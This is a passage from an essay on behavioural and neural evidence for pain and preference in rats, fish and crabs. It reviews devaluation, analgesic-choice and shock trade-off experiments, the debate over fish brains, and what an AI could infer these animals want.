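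One reply is that pain may disrupt careful deliberation while still driving a simpler kind of choice. Cold might pull a rat's attention away from a sweet drink, more strongly as the temperature drops, until the rat leaves. Deliberate reasoning probably evolved late, so most animals may have relied on something like this. Brown and Birch also suggest a middle position, in which one feeling partly suppresses another and the animal compares what remains on a common scale, though the suppression distorts the comparison.

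This seems to me the most plausible reading, though the evidence for it in rats is indirect. Cold in a tunnel is a moderate discomfort that builds up, and the rats in Balasko and Cabanac's experiment kept responding to sweetness throughout. The older rats, whose feeding dropped sharply once the shock reached a certain strength, seem more like animals in too much pain to respond to anything else. If so, smooth weighing and abrupt stopping could both come from felt pain at different intensities, and abrupt stopping wouldn't show that the rats felt nothing.

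If pain distorts an animal's trade-offs mainly while the animal feels it, a rat should demand more sweetness to stay in the cold than to enter it from a warm box, where it can only remember the cold. This can be tested, but there are exceptions in which an imagined pain outweighs a present one. For example, people sometimes accept more pain now to avoid dreading a smaller pain later.

### Pressing a lever for food that has lost its appeal

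A rat could trade off cold against sweetness without knowing what its actions bring about, if cold repelled it and sweetness attracted it from one moment to the next. For an action to be goal-directed, the animal must know what outcome the action produces, and the action must depend on how much the animal values that outcome now.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, psychologists at Cambridge, devised the standard test in *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation* (1981). Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and received a second kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then removed the lever and made some rats ill after they ate the earned pellets, and others ill after they ate the free ones, so that each group came to avoid that kind. When the experimenters returned the lever, pressing it no longer produced food. The rats that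 avoided the earned pellets pressed less than the rats that avoided the free ones.

The test is informative because it leaves out the food. If pellets had still arrived, a rat could have pressed, tasted something disgusting and learned then to stop. Without them, it had to combine two things it had learned separately, that the lever produces this pellet and that this pellet is now unpleasant. The free pellets rule out the possibility that illness makes rats less willing to press in general.

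Psychologists had long suspected that reward instead strengthens a habit of pressing at the sight of the lever. A rat with only this habit would not have learned what pressing was for, and would press just as eagerly after the food lost its appeal. In a 1982 follow-up, Adams found that rats that had earned a hundred pellets pressed less once this happened, while rats that had earned five hundred kept pressing as before. Pressing the lever can therefore reflect either a current want or a leftover habit.

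In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson argue that an action can be explained by a belief and a desire only if it is shown to depend on both. It must depend on the animal's knowledge that the action causes the outcome, and on the outcome's current value to the animal. Lever-pressing can pass both tests, but running towards food may not, even though it looks like the plainest case of wanting. In one experiment they discuss, a food bowl moved away from chicks twice as fast as they approached it and came towards them if they backed off. The chicks kept running after it. Much as with the moth at the lamp, their behaviour did not depend on whether it brought the goal nearer.

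In one experiment, rats learned to work for a sweet solution while very thirsty, and the experimenters then let them drink enough to reduce their thirst. Only the rats that had previously drunk the solution when they weren't thirsty immediately worked less for it. The others first had to find out what it was worth to them in their new state. Similarly, a person who was sick after eating prawns may order them again, expecting to enjoy them, and discover at the first mouthful that they are now revolting.

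Of the devaluation findings, this one comes closest to showing that feeling plays a role. If a rat learns what a drink is worth by drinking it, a natural explanation is that it finds out how good the drink tastes. But its brain could also update a stored value from unfelt signals, and no experiment of this kind rules that out. Devaluation experiments show that a rat has a desire, in the sense of a state that represents an outcome and guides action towards it, but they don't show whether the desire is felt.

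### Injured rats that seek relief

Studies of pain relief address the question more directly. An animal that goes out of its way to get a painkiller gives better evidence that something was bothering it than one that merely pulls away less from a hot plate after receiving the drug. In the second case, the drug may only have dampened a reflex.

Tamara King, Frank Porreca and colleagues used this idea in *Unmasking the tonic-aversive state in neuropathic pain* (2009). They tied off spinal nerves in rats, an injury that in people often causes continuing pain. They gave each rat a pain-relieving drug in one chamber and an inactive injection in another, and later let it move freely between the two without any drug. The injured rats spent more time where they had received the drug clonidine. Uninjured rats showed no such preference, so the drug wasn't simply pleasant, and the injured rats seem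 to have valued it for the relief it gave them.

Another drug, adenosine, made the injured rats less sensitive to touch but did not lead them to prefer the chamber where they had received it. An observer who watched only their paws would have thought both drugs worked. Judging by the rats' choices, adenosine did not relieve whatever they wanted to escape.

An injured rat that returns to a chamber where it was once given a drug is acting on a memory of relief, and nothing in the chamber is helping or hurting it at that moment. The relief may have been unfelt, with the drug ending an unconscious bad state and the brain marking the place accordingly. But that state would have to last as long as the injury, respond to the drugs that ease continuing pain in people, and teach the rat where to go. It would then do nearly everything that pain does in humans, in a brain with a similar structure. Most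 people who accept that other humans feel pain do so on this kind of evidence, plus speech.

Other needs can also reduce pain in rodents. Amber Alhadeff, Nicholas Betley and colleagues reported in 2018 that mice that had gone a day without food had a much weaker long-lasting response to an inflamed paw, though they still reacted to sudden pain. *A parabrachial hub for need-state control of enduring pain* (*Nature*, 2025), by Nitsan Goldstein, Betley and colleagues, traces part of the mechanism to the parabrachial nucleus, a cluster of brainstem cells that passes signals about injury to the rest of the brain. Some of its neurons become more active after an injury and stay that way, and their activity predicts how much a mouse tends the wound. Hunger, thirst and the threat of a predator reduce this activity through a signalling molecule called neuropeptide Y.

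These results suggest that when a hungry mouse ignores its sore paw to look for food, hunger has both strengthened its drive to eat and reduced the pain before the mouse weighs one against the other. This could be how the distortion Brown and Birch describe occurs in the brain. Reducing the pain makes sense for a wild animal, which could starve if it nursed its paw instead of looking for food. It also means that the pain an animal will bear when hungry is a poor guide to how much the same injury would hurt after a meal.

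### What an AI could take a rat to want

An AI could reasonably conclude that a rat prefers a warm route to a cold one, a sweeter drink to a plainer one, and relief to continuing pain. Each preference is for something specific, and the strength of the first two can be measured, since Balasko and Cabanac's surface shows how much cold a thirsty rat will accept for a given amount of sweetness. The chance that rats feel these preferences is high enough that an AI would take a serious moral risk by ignoring them.

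An AI would have to keep track of the conditions under which each preference was measured. An exchange rate measured in thirsty rats holds for thirsty rats but may not hold for others, and measuring how much pain a starving rat will bear would understate how bad the pain is for a rat that has eaten. An AI that watched a rat press a lever thousands of times could not tell whether the rat still wanted the food, but it could find out by changing how much the food was worth to the rat. If the AI supplied whatever a rat would eat, it might feed an appetite that brought no extra enjoyment, like that of the rats with the cooled hypothalamus.

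These experiments leave out much of what would matter most to a rat. They compare drinks, temperatures and chambers over minutes or hours, and provide very little evidence about whether a rat would prefer a long life in a safe cage to a short one in a field. There may be no fact about that yet, if rats learn what an outcome is worth by experiencing it.

The same point complicates much smaller choices. A rat that is no longer thirsty keeps working for a drink until it has tasted the drink in that state, and then works less. An AI that had seen other rats do this would know, before the rat did, that the drink was no longer worth the effort. It could let the rat keep working, or offer it a sip and see what it did next. Offering the sip looks better, and it doesn't require guessing what the rat would think if it could reflect.

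## Fish: strong behavioural evidence and a dispute about the brain

Fish lack the neocortex that rats and humans have, but the evidence about fish is otherwise much like the evidence about rats. Injured fish behave oddly for hours, a painkiller makes them behave more normally, and hungry fish take more risks to get food. People who accept these results still disagree about whether an animal with that kind of brain could feel anything.

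### Trout with acid in their lips

In 2003 Lynne Sneddon, with Victoria Braithwaite and Michael Gentle, reported that rainbow trout have nociceptors around the mouth and face. They also injected bee venom or weak acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, into the lips of live trout. Control trout received salt water injections, to check whether the needle alone upset them. The fish given venom or acid breathed faster and took roughly 170 minutes to start feeding again, compared with roughly 80 for the controls. Emam and Patil (2026), in *Researchers are finding evidence that fish feel pain*, describe the fish rocking from side to side and rubbing their mouths against the tank.

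The rubbing looks the most like pain, but it may be the weakest evidence, since an animal can rub or lick a sore spot by reflex. The changes in the rest of the fish's behaviour are harder to explain as reflexes. Browning and Birch list later experiments in which trout in this condition took fewer precautions against predators and were less wary of unfamiliar objects. Pain that occupies a trout's attention would explain this, but a reflex in the lip would not obviously do so. Morphine greatly reduced these effects.

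Not every attempt to reproduce the original result has succeeded. Newby and Stevens also injected trout with acid, but reported in 2008 that the fish kept feeding and did not rock or rub their lips. Their procedure differed from Sneddon's, so the results don't flatly contradict each other, but the behaviour evidently depends on details that nobody has fully identified.

The morphine result is also disputed. Brian Key, a neuroscientist at the University of Queensland, objects in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness* (2014) that morphine can act in the spinal cord or brainstem as well as higher up, and that nobody knows where it acts in trout. He describes experiments in which rats were injected in one paw with formalin, an irritant. Rats whose forebrains had been disconnected still shook and licked the paw, but morphine reduced this only in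 rats whose forebrains were still connected. Key takes this as a sign that the drug was changing what those rats felt. If morphine calmed trout with a forebrain but not trout without one, by his reasoning that would be a sign that the drug changes what trout feel.

### Goldfish near a shock and zebrafish near a painkiller

Millsopp and Laming (2008) trained goldfish to feed in one part of a tank and then gave them electric shocks there. As the shocks grew stronger, the fish tried to feed less often and spent less time in that area. Fish that had gone longer without food tried more often. A simple escape reflex would explain why the fish left, but not why hungrier fish came back more often.

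Earlier work from the same laboratory suggests that goldfish can do this partly from memory. According to Practical Fishkeeping's *Goldfish remember pain*, they avoided the parts of a tank where they had received shocks for at least 24 hours, while trout strayed back more often. A goldfish deciding whether to feed may therefore be setting its hunger against a shock it remembers, which is closer to weighing the two than to reacting to whatever it senses at that moment.

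Brown and Birch rate the trade-offs found in fish no higher than those found in rats. They would give more weight to a trade-off in which the animal combined information from several senses, drew on memory, and represented its options. They would also want to know whether stronger shocks take over more of the animal's attention.

The zebrafish experiment, also from Sneddon, comes closest to testing what a fish wants. Zebrafish normally prefer a chamber with some features in it to a barren one. After researchers injected them with acid, they went into the barren chamber if its water contained a painkiller. These fish gave up something they liked, apparently to get relief. The experiment has been influential in arguments about fish pain, although Mason and Lavery note that the data were unpublished.

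A simpler explanation to rule out is that irritated fish swim about restlessly and slow down whenever the irritation fades. They would then spend most of their time in the water with the painkiller without ranking one chamber above the other. This can't explain why the injured rats returned to the clonidine chamber, because the drug was no longer there. Removing the painkiller before the final test would show whether zebrafish also remember where they found relief.

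### Key's argument from the brain

Key thinks that none of this behaviour shows pain. Fish whose forebrains have been removed still flee from a net and are about as agile as intact fish. They still react to electric shocks, and many learn to avoid them, though more slowly. Pain in humans arises in the forebrain, so if a fish can flee without one, its fleeing is not evidence of pain. He adds that fish keep swimming against a current after losing their tail fins, whereas an animal in pain ought to rest the injured part. This last point seems weak, because a fish that stops swimming may lose its food or its place in the water, and the injured trout did change their behaviour for hours.

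His main argument is anatomical. Key (2016), in *Why fish do not feel pain*, bases it on the principle that structure determines function. With the details from his earlier paper, it goes roughly as follows:

1. In humans, feeling pain depends on the cortex.
2. The cortex can do this because of how it is built. It has separate regions for different senses, maps of the body's surface, layers of cells, narrow columns of neurons that link the layers, and dense connections running in both directions between regions.
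3. A vertebrate needs these features, or others that do the same job, to feel anything.
4. Fish have neither.
5. Therefore fish do not feel pain.

Few scientists would dispute the first step. Some of Key's best evidence for the second comes from vision. Magnetic pulses that interrupted signals returning to the primary visual cortex from higher areas also disrupted people's awareness of what they were looking at. Key infers that feeling depends on signals passing back and forth between brain regions, and he expects pain to work similarly.

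The fourth step combines anatomical observations with gaps in the evidence. The pallium, the part of a fish's forebrain that corresponds most closely to the cortex, has no layers, and visual signals seem to spread diffusely through it instead of going to separate, mapped areas. Key also reports a lack of evidence for the fine columns, but this doesn't show that fish don't have them. Some fish do have layers and column-like modules in the midbrain, but he argues that these don't have the long-range return connections that feeling requires. He acknowledges that he is extrapolating from studies of a small number of ray-finned fish to about 30,000 species.

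Most of the criticism is about the third step. Manzotti replies that what is necessary for pain in mammals may not be necessary in every organism, and Godfrey-Smith similarly says that pain may have different neural bases in different animals. In the ironically titled *Why babies do not feel pain*, Segner (2016) argues that brain structure and function are less directly related than Key supposes. Mason and Lavery add that even if we knew a brain with some property was conscious, we would learn nothing from that about whether a brain with 90 or 80 per cent of the property was conscious.

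A bird's pallium isn't layered like a mammal's cortex, yet Key accepts that birds probably have what consciousness requires, because distinct regions of the pallium act like layers and have columns, maps and strong connections. In his 2016 response to commentators, he complains that some of them wrongly took him to deny pain to every animal without a human cortex. The complaint is fair, but his argument still depends on identifying features that "do the same job" as those in mammals, and for that we would have to know which job produces feeling. Key looks for equivalents of the features he found in mammals, so an animal that produced pain in some other way would fail his test even when it was in pain.

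If pain can arise in many kinds of brain, the critics also need to explain why a trout is a better candidate for it than a paramecium, and they have no accepted theory of consciousness to rely on. Fish do differ from paramecia in some relevant ways. Recordings from goldfish and trout show that injury signals reach the forebrain, as they do in mammals. According to *Fish Welfare in Recirculating Aquaculture Systems (RAS)* (2026), a panel of the European Food Safety Authority concluded that some fish have brain structures "potentially capable of experiencing pain and fear". Key replies that activity in a forebrain isn't a feeling, which is true, but the same is true of recordings from rats.

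Key's argument therefore seems to lower confidence that fish feel pain without proving that they don't. Someone who thought there was a one in three chance that he was right about what feeling requires would still think he was probably wrong, and in that case the answer would depend on the behavioural evidence. Many of the specialists who replied to him seem similarly uncertain. Mason and Lavery counted 43 responses to the 2016 paper and found that 83 per cent took no firm stance on whether fish can feel pain.

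### Discarding tests that unfeeling systems can pass

Mason and Lavery share some of Key's doubts about the behavioural evidence but not his confidence about the brain. They would ask two questions about any proposed sign of sentience. Can a system that almost certainly feels nothing do the same thing? And in humans, does it always accompany a feeling that people report, and if so, what kind? Their comparison cases for the first question include severed spinal cords and decerebrate animals, which have no working forebrain. If one of these passes a test, a sceptic can say that a fish might also pass it without being sentient.

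Most of the familiar evidence about fish fails the first question:

| What fish do | A comparison case that does something similar |
|---|---|
| Rub or tend an injury | Decerebrate rats lick and bite the injured spot |
| React less after a painkiller | Morphine weakens tail withdrawal in rats with severed spinal cords |
| Respond differently when hungry | Decerebrate rats take in more sugar solution when deprived of food |
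| Avoid places where they received shocks | A single-celled organism learns to avoid bright places paired with shock |
| Learn to link events separated by a gap | Decerebrate guinea pigs and sleeping people do the same |

The zebrafish result also fails, because Mason and Lavery regard going to a place where a painkiller works as ordinary Pavlovian learning. On the last row, they disagree with Birch's team, which gave some weight to trace conditioning. Mason and Lavery think only a more demanding version, in which the subject learns how long the gap lasts, may require awareness.

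Learning a new and arbitrary action for a reward, rather than adjusting an action the animal already performs, may still count as evidence of preferences. No one has shown that a severed spinal cord can learn this way, and the evidence that decerebrate animals can is weak. Some fish can. Researchers have trained Siamese fighting fish to swim through hoops for the chance to display to a rival, and goldfish to bump a lever for food. In one experiment, goldfish learned to jump over a hurdle to change a pattern of lights to one that signalled no shock was coming, which is very different from flinching.

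Whether any of this requires feeling depends on the second question, which nobody has answered yet. Mason and Lavery propose testing it in people. Volunteers would get several controls, one of which would deliver a reward too faint to notice. If they never learned to use that control but readily learned to use one with a reward they could feel, the trained goldfish would be good evidence of felt reward. If they did learn to use it, this kind of learning would not require feeling, and the goldfish evidence would be added to the table.

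Another possible test is to train animals to report their own state. Researchers have trained rats to press one lever when they have a hangover and another when they don't. The rats also press the hangover lever during morphine withdrawal and after an eight-hour shift in their day, which is equivalent to jet lag. They appear to be classifying these states by how they feel, although the drugs work in different ways. Mason and Lavery think similar results from fish might be very persuasive, particularly if the fish could decline to answer when unsure and were penalised for guessing wrong.

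They also distinguish perceiving from feeling good or bad. Cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish, can recognise themselves in a mirror. Mason and Lavery regard this as strong evidence that the wrasse consciously see and sense their own movements, contrary to the view that fish experience nothing. But a fish could have such experiences and never feel pain. To connect perception with pain, Mason and Lavery suggest giving a fish a painful mark that it can see only in a mirror, then putting a harmless copy of the mark where the fish can see it directly. If the fish reacted with alarm, it would be connecting the sight of the mark with how it had felt.

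The screen is useful, but it may exclude too much evidence. A test that a system without feelings can pass can't prove sentience, but passing it is still evidence if sentient animals are more likely to pass. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that nine in ten sentient animals would pass a test and so would three in ten animals without feelings. Passing would then triple the odds that an animal is sentient. Mason and Lavery are right that responses "as consistent" with unawareness as with awareness tell us little, however many we collect. But the comparison cases show only that systems without feelings can pass, not that they are as likely to pass as sentient animals.

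The comparisons are also less exact than a table makes them look. Drinking more sugar solution when hungry, as decerebrate rats do, is different from returning to a place where the animal has been shocked. Mason and Lavery quote a description of decerebrate rats that go straight back to grooming once the painful stimulus stops, without prolonged licking of the injury or avoidance of the experimenter. Trout stayed off their food for hours, although the acid may have gone on irritating them. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *fish feel pain* argues that one reflex doesn't usually make an animal less responsive to an unrelated threat. Of the older evidence, the trout's reduced caution around new objects seems hardest to explain with the comparison cases.

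### The call for a higher standard of evidence

The most prominent recent sceptical review is *Reasons to Be Skeptical about Sentience and Pain in Fishes and Aquatic Invertebrates* (2024), by Ben Diggles and a large group of colleagues, including Key. They give ten reasons for caution and address much of their argument to lawmakers. They say they support animal welfare, but argue that rules about it should rest on validated measures that others can check, and that laws based on claims about sentience could do unintended harm, including to the food supply. They place the burden of proof on those who say that fish feel pain.

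*A Kettle of Fish* (2022) gives some support to their complaint about the literature. It reviewed 349 articles, published between 1990 and 2020, that referred to traits such as pain, fear or anxiety in fish. Only eight investigated whether fish have such states, and most of the rest assumed it. Those eight reported ten results, eight positive and two inconclusive. The number of papers that mention fish sentience is therefore a very poor measure of how well researchers have tested it. The recent overview by Emam and Patil still relies heavily on experiments published in 2003 and 2005.

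Diggles and colleagues' argument about consequences is easier to answer. Mason and Lavery, responding to an earlier version of it, agree that the evidence for fish sentience is inconclusive but still treat the fish in their own laboratory as sentient. Where a practice might cause extreme pain, they suggest asking whether we are sure that the animal is *not* sentient. They also note that meat production in the European Union stayed about the same after a treaty recognised animals as sentient in 2009. Their figures cover cattle, pigs, sheep and goats, so they are only indirect evidence that fish farming would be unaffected.

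The two sides are partly answering different questions. A scientist can reasonably refuse to say that fish feel pain until better tests exist. Someone about to cut the fins off a live fish has to decide what to do before then, even if the decision is to wait for proof. Birch's framework, which counts all adult vertebrates as sentience candidates, addresses how to act without that proof.

### What an AI could take a fish to want

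An AI could reasonably infer that an injured trout, goldfish or zebrafish wants relief. These fish avoid what injures them and remember where it happened, and the available evidence suggests that zebrafish will give up better surroundings for a painkiller. We don't know whether fish feel the relief, but an AI that ignored the possibility would risk being wrong about a very large number of animals. Emam and Patil estimate that farms and fisheries kill more than a trillion each year.

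An AI would have to be careful about what the preference was for. A zebrafish that swims into a barren chamber with painkiller in the water wants the painkiller, so an AI that responded by removing the plants from every tank would be making the same kind of mistake as thinking that a shocked crab dislikes its shell. As with rats, what a starved goldfish will put up with to reach food is a poor guide to how much shocks bother it.

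The AI would also have to be careful about applying this evidence to all fish. Most of the experiments used a few species of teleosts, a group of around 40 orders that contains nearly all living fish. Sharks and rays are only distantly related to teleosts, and at least some seem to lack nociceptors, so cuts and burns may not hurt them. They may still have other feelings, such as fear, that research on pain would miss.

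There is much less evidence about what fish prefer beyond relief from injury. Smith and Gray, in *Goldfish in a tank*, offered goldfish tank floors with particles of different sizes. The fish foraged for longer over finer particles, but didn't distinguish between coarse sand and gravel. Sullivan, Lawrence and Blache (2016), in *Why did the fish cross the tank?*, measured how much 20 goldfish valued real and artificial plants, and remarked that there was very little research on what ornamental fish prefer, although people keep billions of them. An AI looking after a goldfish could give it sand to forage in, but could only guess how much food, space or company the fish would give up for the sand.

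## Hermit crabs and shore crabs: weighing a shock against a shell

Researchers have come close to measuring what hermit crabs would give up for their shells, though nobody seems to have measured what a goldfish would give up for a sandy floor. *Pagurus bernhardus*, the common hermit crab of European shores, needs a shell to protect its soft abdomen, and good shells are scarce. Many crabs live in shells that are cramped, cracked or too heavy, and they readily inspect any others they come across. They hardly ever leave a shell without another to move into.

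Robert Elwood and his colleagues at Queen's University Belfast tested this reluctance in a series of experiments. They gave crabs electric shocks inside their shells to find out how strong a shock had to be before a crab would leave, and whether that depended on how good the shell was.

### How a crab compares two shells

The experiments make sense only if crabs rank shells, and there is good evidence that they do. *Hermit crabs, shells, and sentience* (Elwood, 2022) describes how they assess them. A crab that sees an empty shell is more likely to approach it if its own is too small. It runs its claws over the outside, turns the shell round and reaches in. When researchers lengthened the claws of a land-living species with wax, the crabs treated shells as smaller than they were, so they seem to use their claws to measure shells. After moving in, a crab often keeps hold of its old shell, examines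 it again and sometimes moves back.

When researchers blocked the openings of shells with cement, hermit crabs tried for longer to get into a shell of the right size than a very small one. They gave up sooner if the shell they already had was good. Their effort depended on both shells, as we would expect if the crabs were comparing the two.

The ranking also shifts with circumstances, as a pig's wish for straw does. When crabs smell a predator that peels shells open, they choose large, loose shells that they can withdraw deep into. When they smell one that crushes shells, they choose small, light shells, which are easier to run in.

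### A twitch at nine volts and a decision at fifteen or eighteen

In the first shock experiment, published in 2009, Mirjam Appel and Elwood housed some crabs in flat periwinkle shells, which the species prefers, and others in grey top shells, which it likes less. Wires through small holes in the shell carried shocks to the crab's abdomen. Each shock lasted a second and was stronger than the one before.

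The crabs first reacted by pulling back into the shell or hunching towards the ground with their legs drawn in. Diggles (2018), in *Review of some scientific issues related to crustacean welfare*, a hostile survey of the field, gives the voltage for this first reaction as 9.0 to 9.1, whichever shell the crab was in. Most crabs eventually climbed out. According to Elwood, they did so at an average of 14.99 volts from the top shells and 17.7 volts from the periwinkles. A crab that matched these averages would have behaved as follows:

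| Shock | Crab in a less preferred shell | Crab in a preferred shell |
|---|---|---|
| 5 volts | No visible reaction | No visible reaction |
| 12 volts | Twitches and stays | Twitches and stays |
| 16 volts | Leaves | Twitches and stays |
| 18 volts | Leaves | Leaves |

The twitch is consistent with a reflex because it starts at the same voltage however much the crab would lose by leaving its shell. Crabs with more to lose tolerate stronger shocks before they leave, so Elwood calls leaving a decision and does not infer pain from the twitch.

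The twitch also serves as a control. If crabs in periwinkle shells had held out longer only because less of the shock reached them, or because the shell made them less sensitive, they should also have twitched later. They didn't, so the shocks seem to have reached both groups equally, and the shell must have affected what happened between detecting the shock and acting on it. Recording only when the crabs left their shells could not have shown this.

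One remaining rival explanation is that a periwinkle shell may offer a firmer grip than a top shell, so a strong shock might dislodge a crab from a top shell sooner without the crab deciding anything. Hermit crabs hold on by gripping the column in the middle of the shell. Elwood describes crabs that lost more fights when researchers had removed part of the column, although the crabs showed no dislike of such shells when choosing. Crabs can therefore be better at holding on to one shell than another without liking it more. Later experiments make this explanation less likely.

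### Steady shocks, the smell of a predator and a new shell

In *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, Elwood and Appel (2009) gave each crab ten shocks at a constant 8 volts, twenty seconds apart. Far fewer crabs left their shells than when the voltage had risen, but again more of them left the less preferred shells.

The crabs that stayed in their shells were more informative. Twenty seconds after the last shock, the researchers offered each of them a new, empty shell of the same species as its own. Compared with crabs that had received no shocks, they approached the new shell sooner, reached inside it fewer times and were more likely to move in. Twitching had not driven them out of their old shells, but they now seemed to want those shells less. A better grip on the old shell can't explain why they took a new one more readily.

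Appel and Elwood (2009), in *Gender differences, responsiveness and memory of a potentially painful event*, then lengthened the wait. Elwood (2025), in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, gives the delays as five minutes, thirty minutes, two hours and a day. With all the delays combined, shocked crabs were more likely to touch the new shell and to move into it. Among crabs that waited a day, the differences he reports are in how carefully they checked the new shell. Shocked crabs reached into it fewer times, and fewer of them thrust their abdomens in and out after moving in, which is how a crab tests the fit.

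A reflex cannot explain an effect that lasts a day. Elwood also rules out learning, because the crabs had never before had the chance to swap shells after a shock. This excludes a learned habit of swapping, but a crab could still have learned to associate its shell with the shock. Mason and Lavery would not count that association as a sign of feeling, but it would still be a change in how the crab ranked its shells. Shocks also don't simply make crustaceans avoid enclosed places. In experiments on anxiety, crayfish shocked in the open later spent more time in the dark.

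Barry Magee and Elwood varied the danger outside the shell instead of the shell's quality. In *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs* (2016), the shocks began at 1 volt and rose by a volt every ten seconds until the crab left or the voltage reached 25. In water with no added smell, 95 per cent of the crabs left, compared with 80 per cent when the water smelled of an animal that doesn't prey on them and 41 per cent when it smelled of a predator. A smell in the water can't change how well a shell fits, so this result is hard to explain by how well the crabs could grip their shells.

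Unlike the shell result, the result with the predator's smell showed that the crabs that left did so at about the same voltage in every group. If the smell had made every crab more reluctant to leave, those that did leave should have tolerated higher voltages first. Instead, it seems to have kept some crabs in their shells at every voltage tested and made little difference to the rest. That looks more like an all-or-nothing response than the gradual trade-off between cold and sweetness in Balasko and Cabanac's rats. Diggles adds that smells of possible food also kept crabs in their shells, so part of the effect may be a general response to strong smells. The gap between 80 and 41 per cent suggests that the predator's smell had a further effect.

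### Shore crabs in the light

A hermit crab leaving its shell is responding to a shock it is receiving at that moment. Researchers can use shore crabs, *Carcinus maenas*, to test whether a crab can weigh a shock it only remembers. Shore crabs hide under rocks by day, and one placed in a bright tank with a dark shelter almost always enters the shelter.

In *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, Barr and Elwood (2024) report an experiment they ran in 2008. They placed each of 60 crabs in the lit half of a tank twenty times, for two minutes at a time. The crabs were in six groups of ten, each with a different combination of light and shock. The light was either dim (180 lux) or more than ten times as bright, and on entering the shelter a crab received a shock of 6 volts, a shock of 12 volts or none. A crab that weighed the shock against the light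 should have entered the shelter more often when the light was bright and the shock weak.

Over the last five trials, crabs entered more often in bright light and less often when earlier shocks had been stronger. They had to decide before receiving any shock on each trial, so those shocks could affect their choice only through memory.

Several other results fit less well. In dim light, even crabs that had never received a shock entered the shelter less and less, so shocks did not cause all of the decline. Barr and Elwood suggest that the crabs disliked being lifted out of the shelter at the end of each trial. Over the whole experiment, the shock made a marked difference in bright light but hardly any in dim light, where one might have expected it to deter crabs most because they had little to lose by staying out. The crabs in dim light probably cared too little about the shelter for a shock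 to put them off much further. In the last five trials, light and shock each had an effect, but neither changed the size of the other's effect. A crab that adds up its reasons could produce this pattern, but so could two separate tendencies, one to avoid light and one to avoid places that shock, without any comparison between them.

The crabs' exits showed no trade-off either. Only six crabs came out of the shelter, all of them among the twenty that received 12 volts. Four of the six had dim light outside and two had bright light. This difference is in the predicted direction, but six crabs are far too few to establish anything. Barr and Elwood say that a proper test would need stronger or repeated shocks, like those in the hermit crab experiments. They also replaced any crab that shed a leg, which may have removed some of the most affected animals.

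Shocked crabs took longer to enter the shelter, and some pressed against the walls of the tank or tried to climb them. Barr and Elwood think the crabs were searching for somewhere else to hide. The climbing suggests the delay wasn't just due to the shock impairing their legs.

Other experiments show what shore crabs learn about a place where they are shocked. The university announced one of these, by Magee and Elwood, under the headline *'Shell-shocked' crabs can feel pain* (2013), which claims more than the experiment showed. Ninety crabs had a choice of two dark shelters, one of which delivered a shock every five seconds for as long as a crab stayed in it. On the second trial, most crabs returned to the shelter they had first chosen, whether or not it had shocked them. On the third, crabs that had been shocked on both earlier trials were more likely to switch. Crabs came out of a shelter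 only if they had been shocked there.

However, when the researchers changed the starting position, they found that the crabs had learned which way to walk, not what the safe shelter looked like. An observer could easily mistake this habit for a preference for the shelter itself. In a later version, crabs could reach only one shelter at a time, alternating between the safe one and the one that shocked them. They developed no preference for the safe shelter, though they did leave the other one faster as the trials went on.

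### Objections to the shocks

Neither side of this dispute is neutral. Elwood is mostly defending his own laboratory's work, and he notes that many of his critics have links to the fishing industry. Diggles, who works for the Australian firm DigsFish Services, warns against needless regulation here, as he does with fish.

His main complaint is about the electric shocks. Current, not voltage, activates tissue, but the Belfast papers give only voltages. A shock can also set off any cell that responds to electricity, including muscle, and nobody has recorded a crustacean's nociceptors firing in response to one. He suggests that shocks this mild might feel like no more than a buzz, an itch or a tingle on human skin.

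Elwood and his colleagues used shocks because they could repeat them exactly and deliver them while the animal was behaving normally. He accepts that nobody has shown what a shock does inside a crustacean's nervous system. In fruit flies, shock and heat travel by separate routes and then converge on the same dopamine neurons, and recordings from shore crabs show that acid and pressure on the body produce activity in the brain. Neither finding directly addresses Diggles's objection, but the crabs' behaviour is better evidence against it. If a shock simply forced a crab's muscles to let go, the smell of a predator should not have kept the crab in its shell, and the crab should not have inspected new shells differently a day later.

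Diggles may also concede more than he intends with his alternative. An itch is a feeling, and usually an unpleasant one. If the crabs were getting away from an itch, then something bothered them, even if "pain" is the wrong word for it.

Crabs do not meet electric shocks on the shore, but they do leave their shells for other reasons. They abandon a shell within minutes if it is buried in sand, where they might suffocate, but may stay for more than an hour in one that an experimenter has clamped in place. *Metabolic and behavioural effects of hermit crab shell removal techniques* concludes that crabs experience two laboratory methods of removing them, heating the shell and cracking it, as strongly negative. Elwood once watched a large crab move into a shell that already had a tiny crab inside. The large crab jerked, came out, felt around the interior with its claws and went back in. Crabs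 that left their shells after shocks did much the same, as though something were inside with them. Some also touched their abdomens, or rapped on the empty shell as they would to evict a rival.

A more serious problem is the lack of independent replication, since all the hermit crab shock experiments described here come from Elwood's group. Brown and Birch warn against putting too much weight on any single finding for this reason. The closest support from outside the group comes from marbled crayfish, which prefer blue light to white. After receiving shocks in the blue arm of a maze, most of them chose the white arm, and still did so a day later. This shows that shocks can reverse a crustacean's preference, but it doesn't test whether the animal weighs shocks against anything else.

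Attempts to reproduce wound-tending have had mixed results. In 2008 Elwood's group reported that prawns rubbed and groomed an antenna treated with acid or caustic soda, and did so less if the antenna had first received a local anaesthetic. Two years later, Puri and Faulkes found no extra grooming in three other species. Elwood replies that they used a different acid, an unsuitable statistical test, and 17 to 24 animals for each comparison where his group had used 144. These differences could have led them to miss a real effect. He adds that five further studies of decapods have found responses to irritant chemicals. In one of these, by another group, crabs injected in a claw with formalin rubbed it and used it less when walking, and a fifth of them shed it. These studies are better evidence that the effect is real, though several came from Elwood's own laboratory.

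The evidence on painkillers gives weaker support for pain in crabs. Early reports that morphine dulled crustaceans' responses to shock seem to have been mistaken, because it mainly stops shore crabs from moving about. When Barr and Elwood tested it properly, morphine did not reduce the crabs' avoidance of shocks or their rubbing of an injured leg. Crabs may control pain by some other chemical means, but Elwood admits that researchers would have cited reduced responses as evidence of pain.

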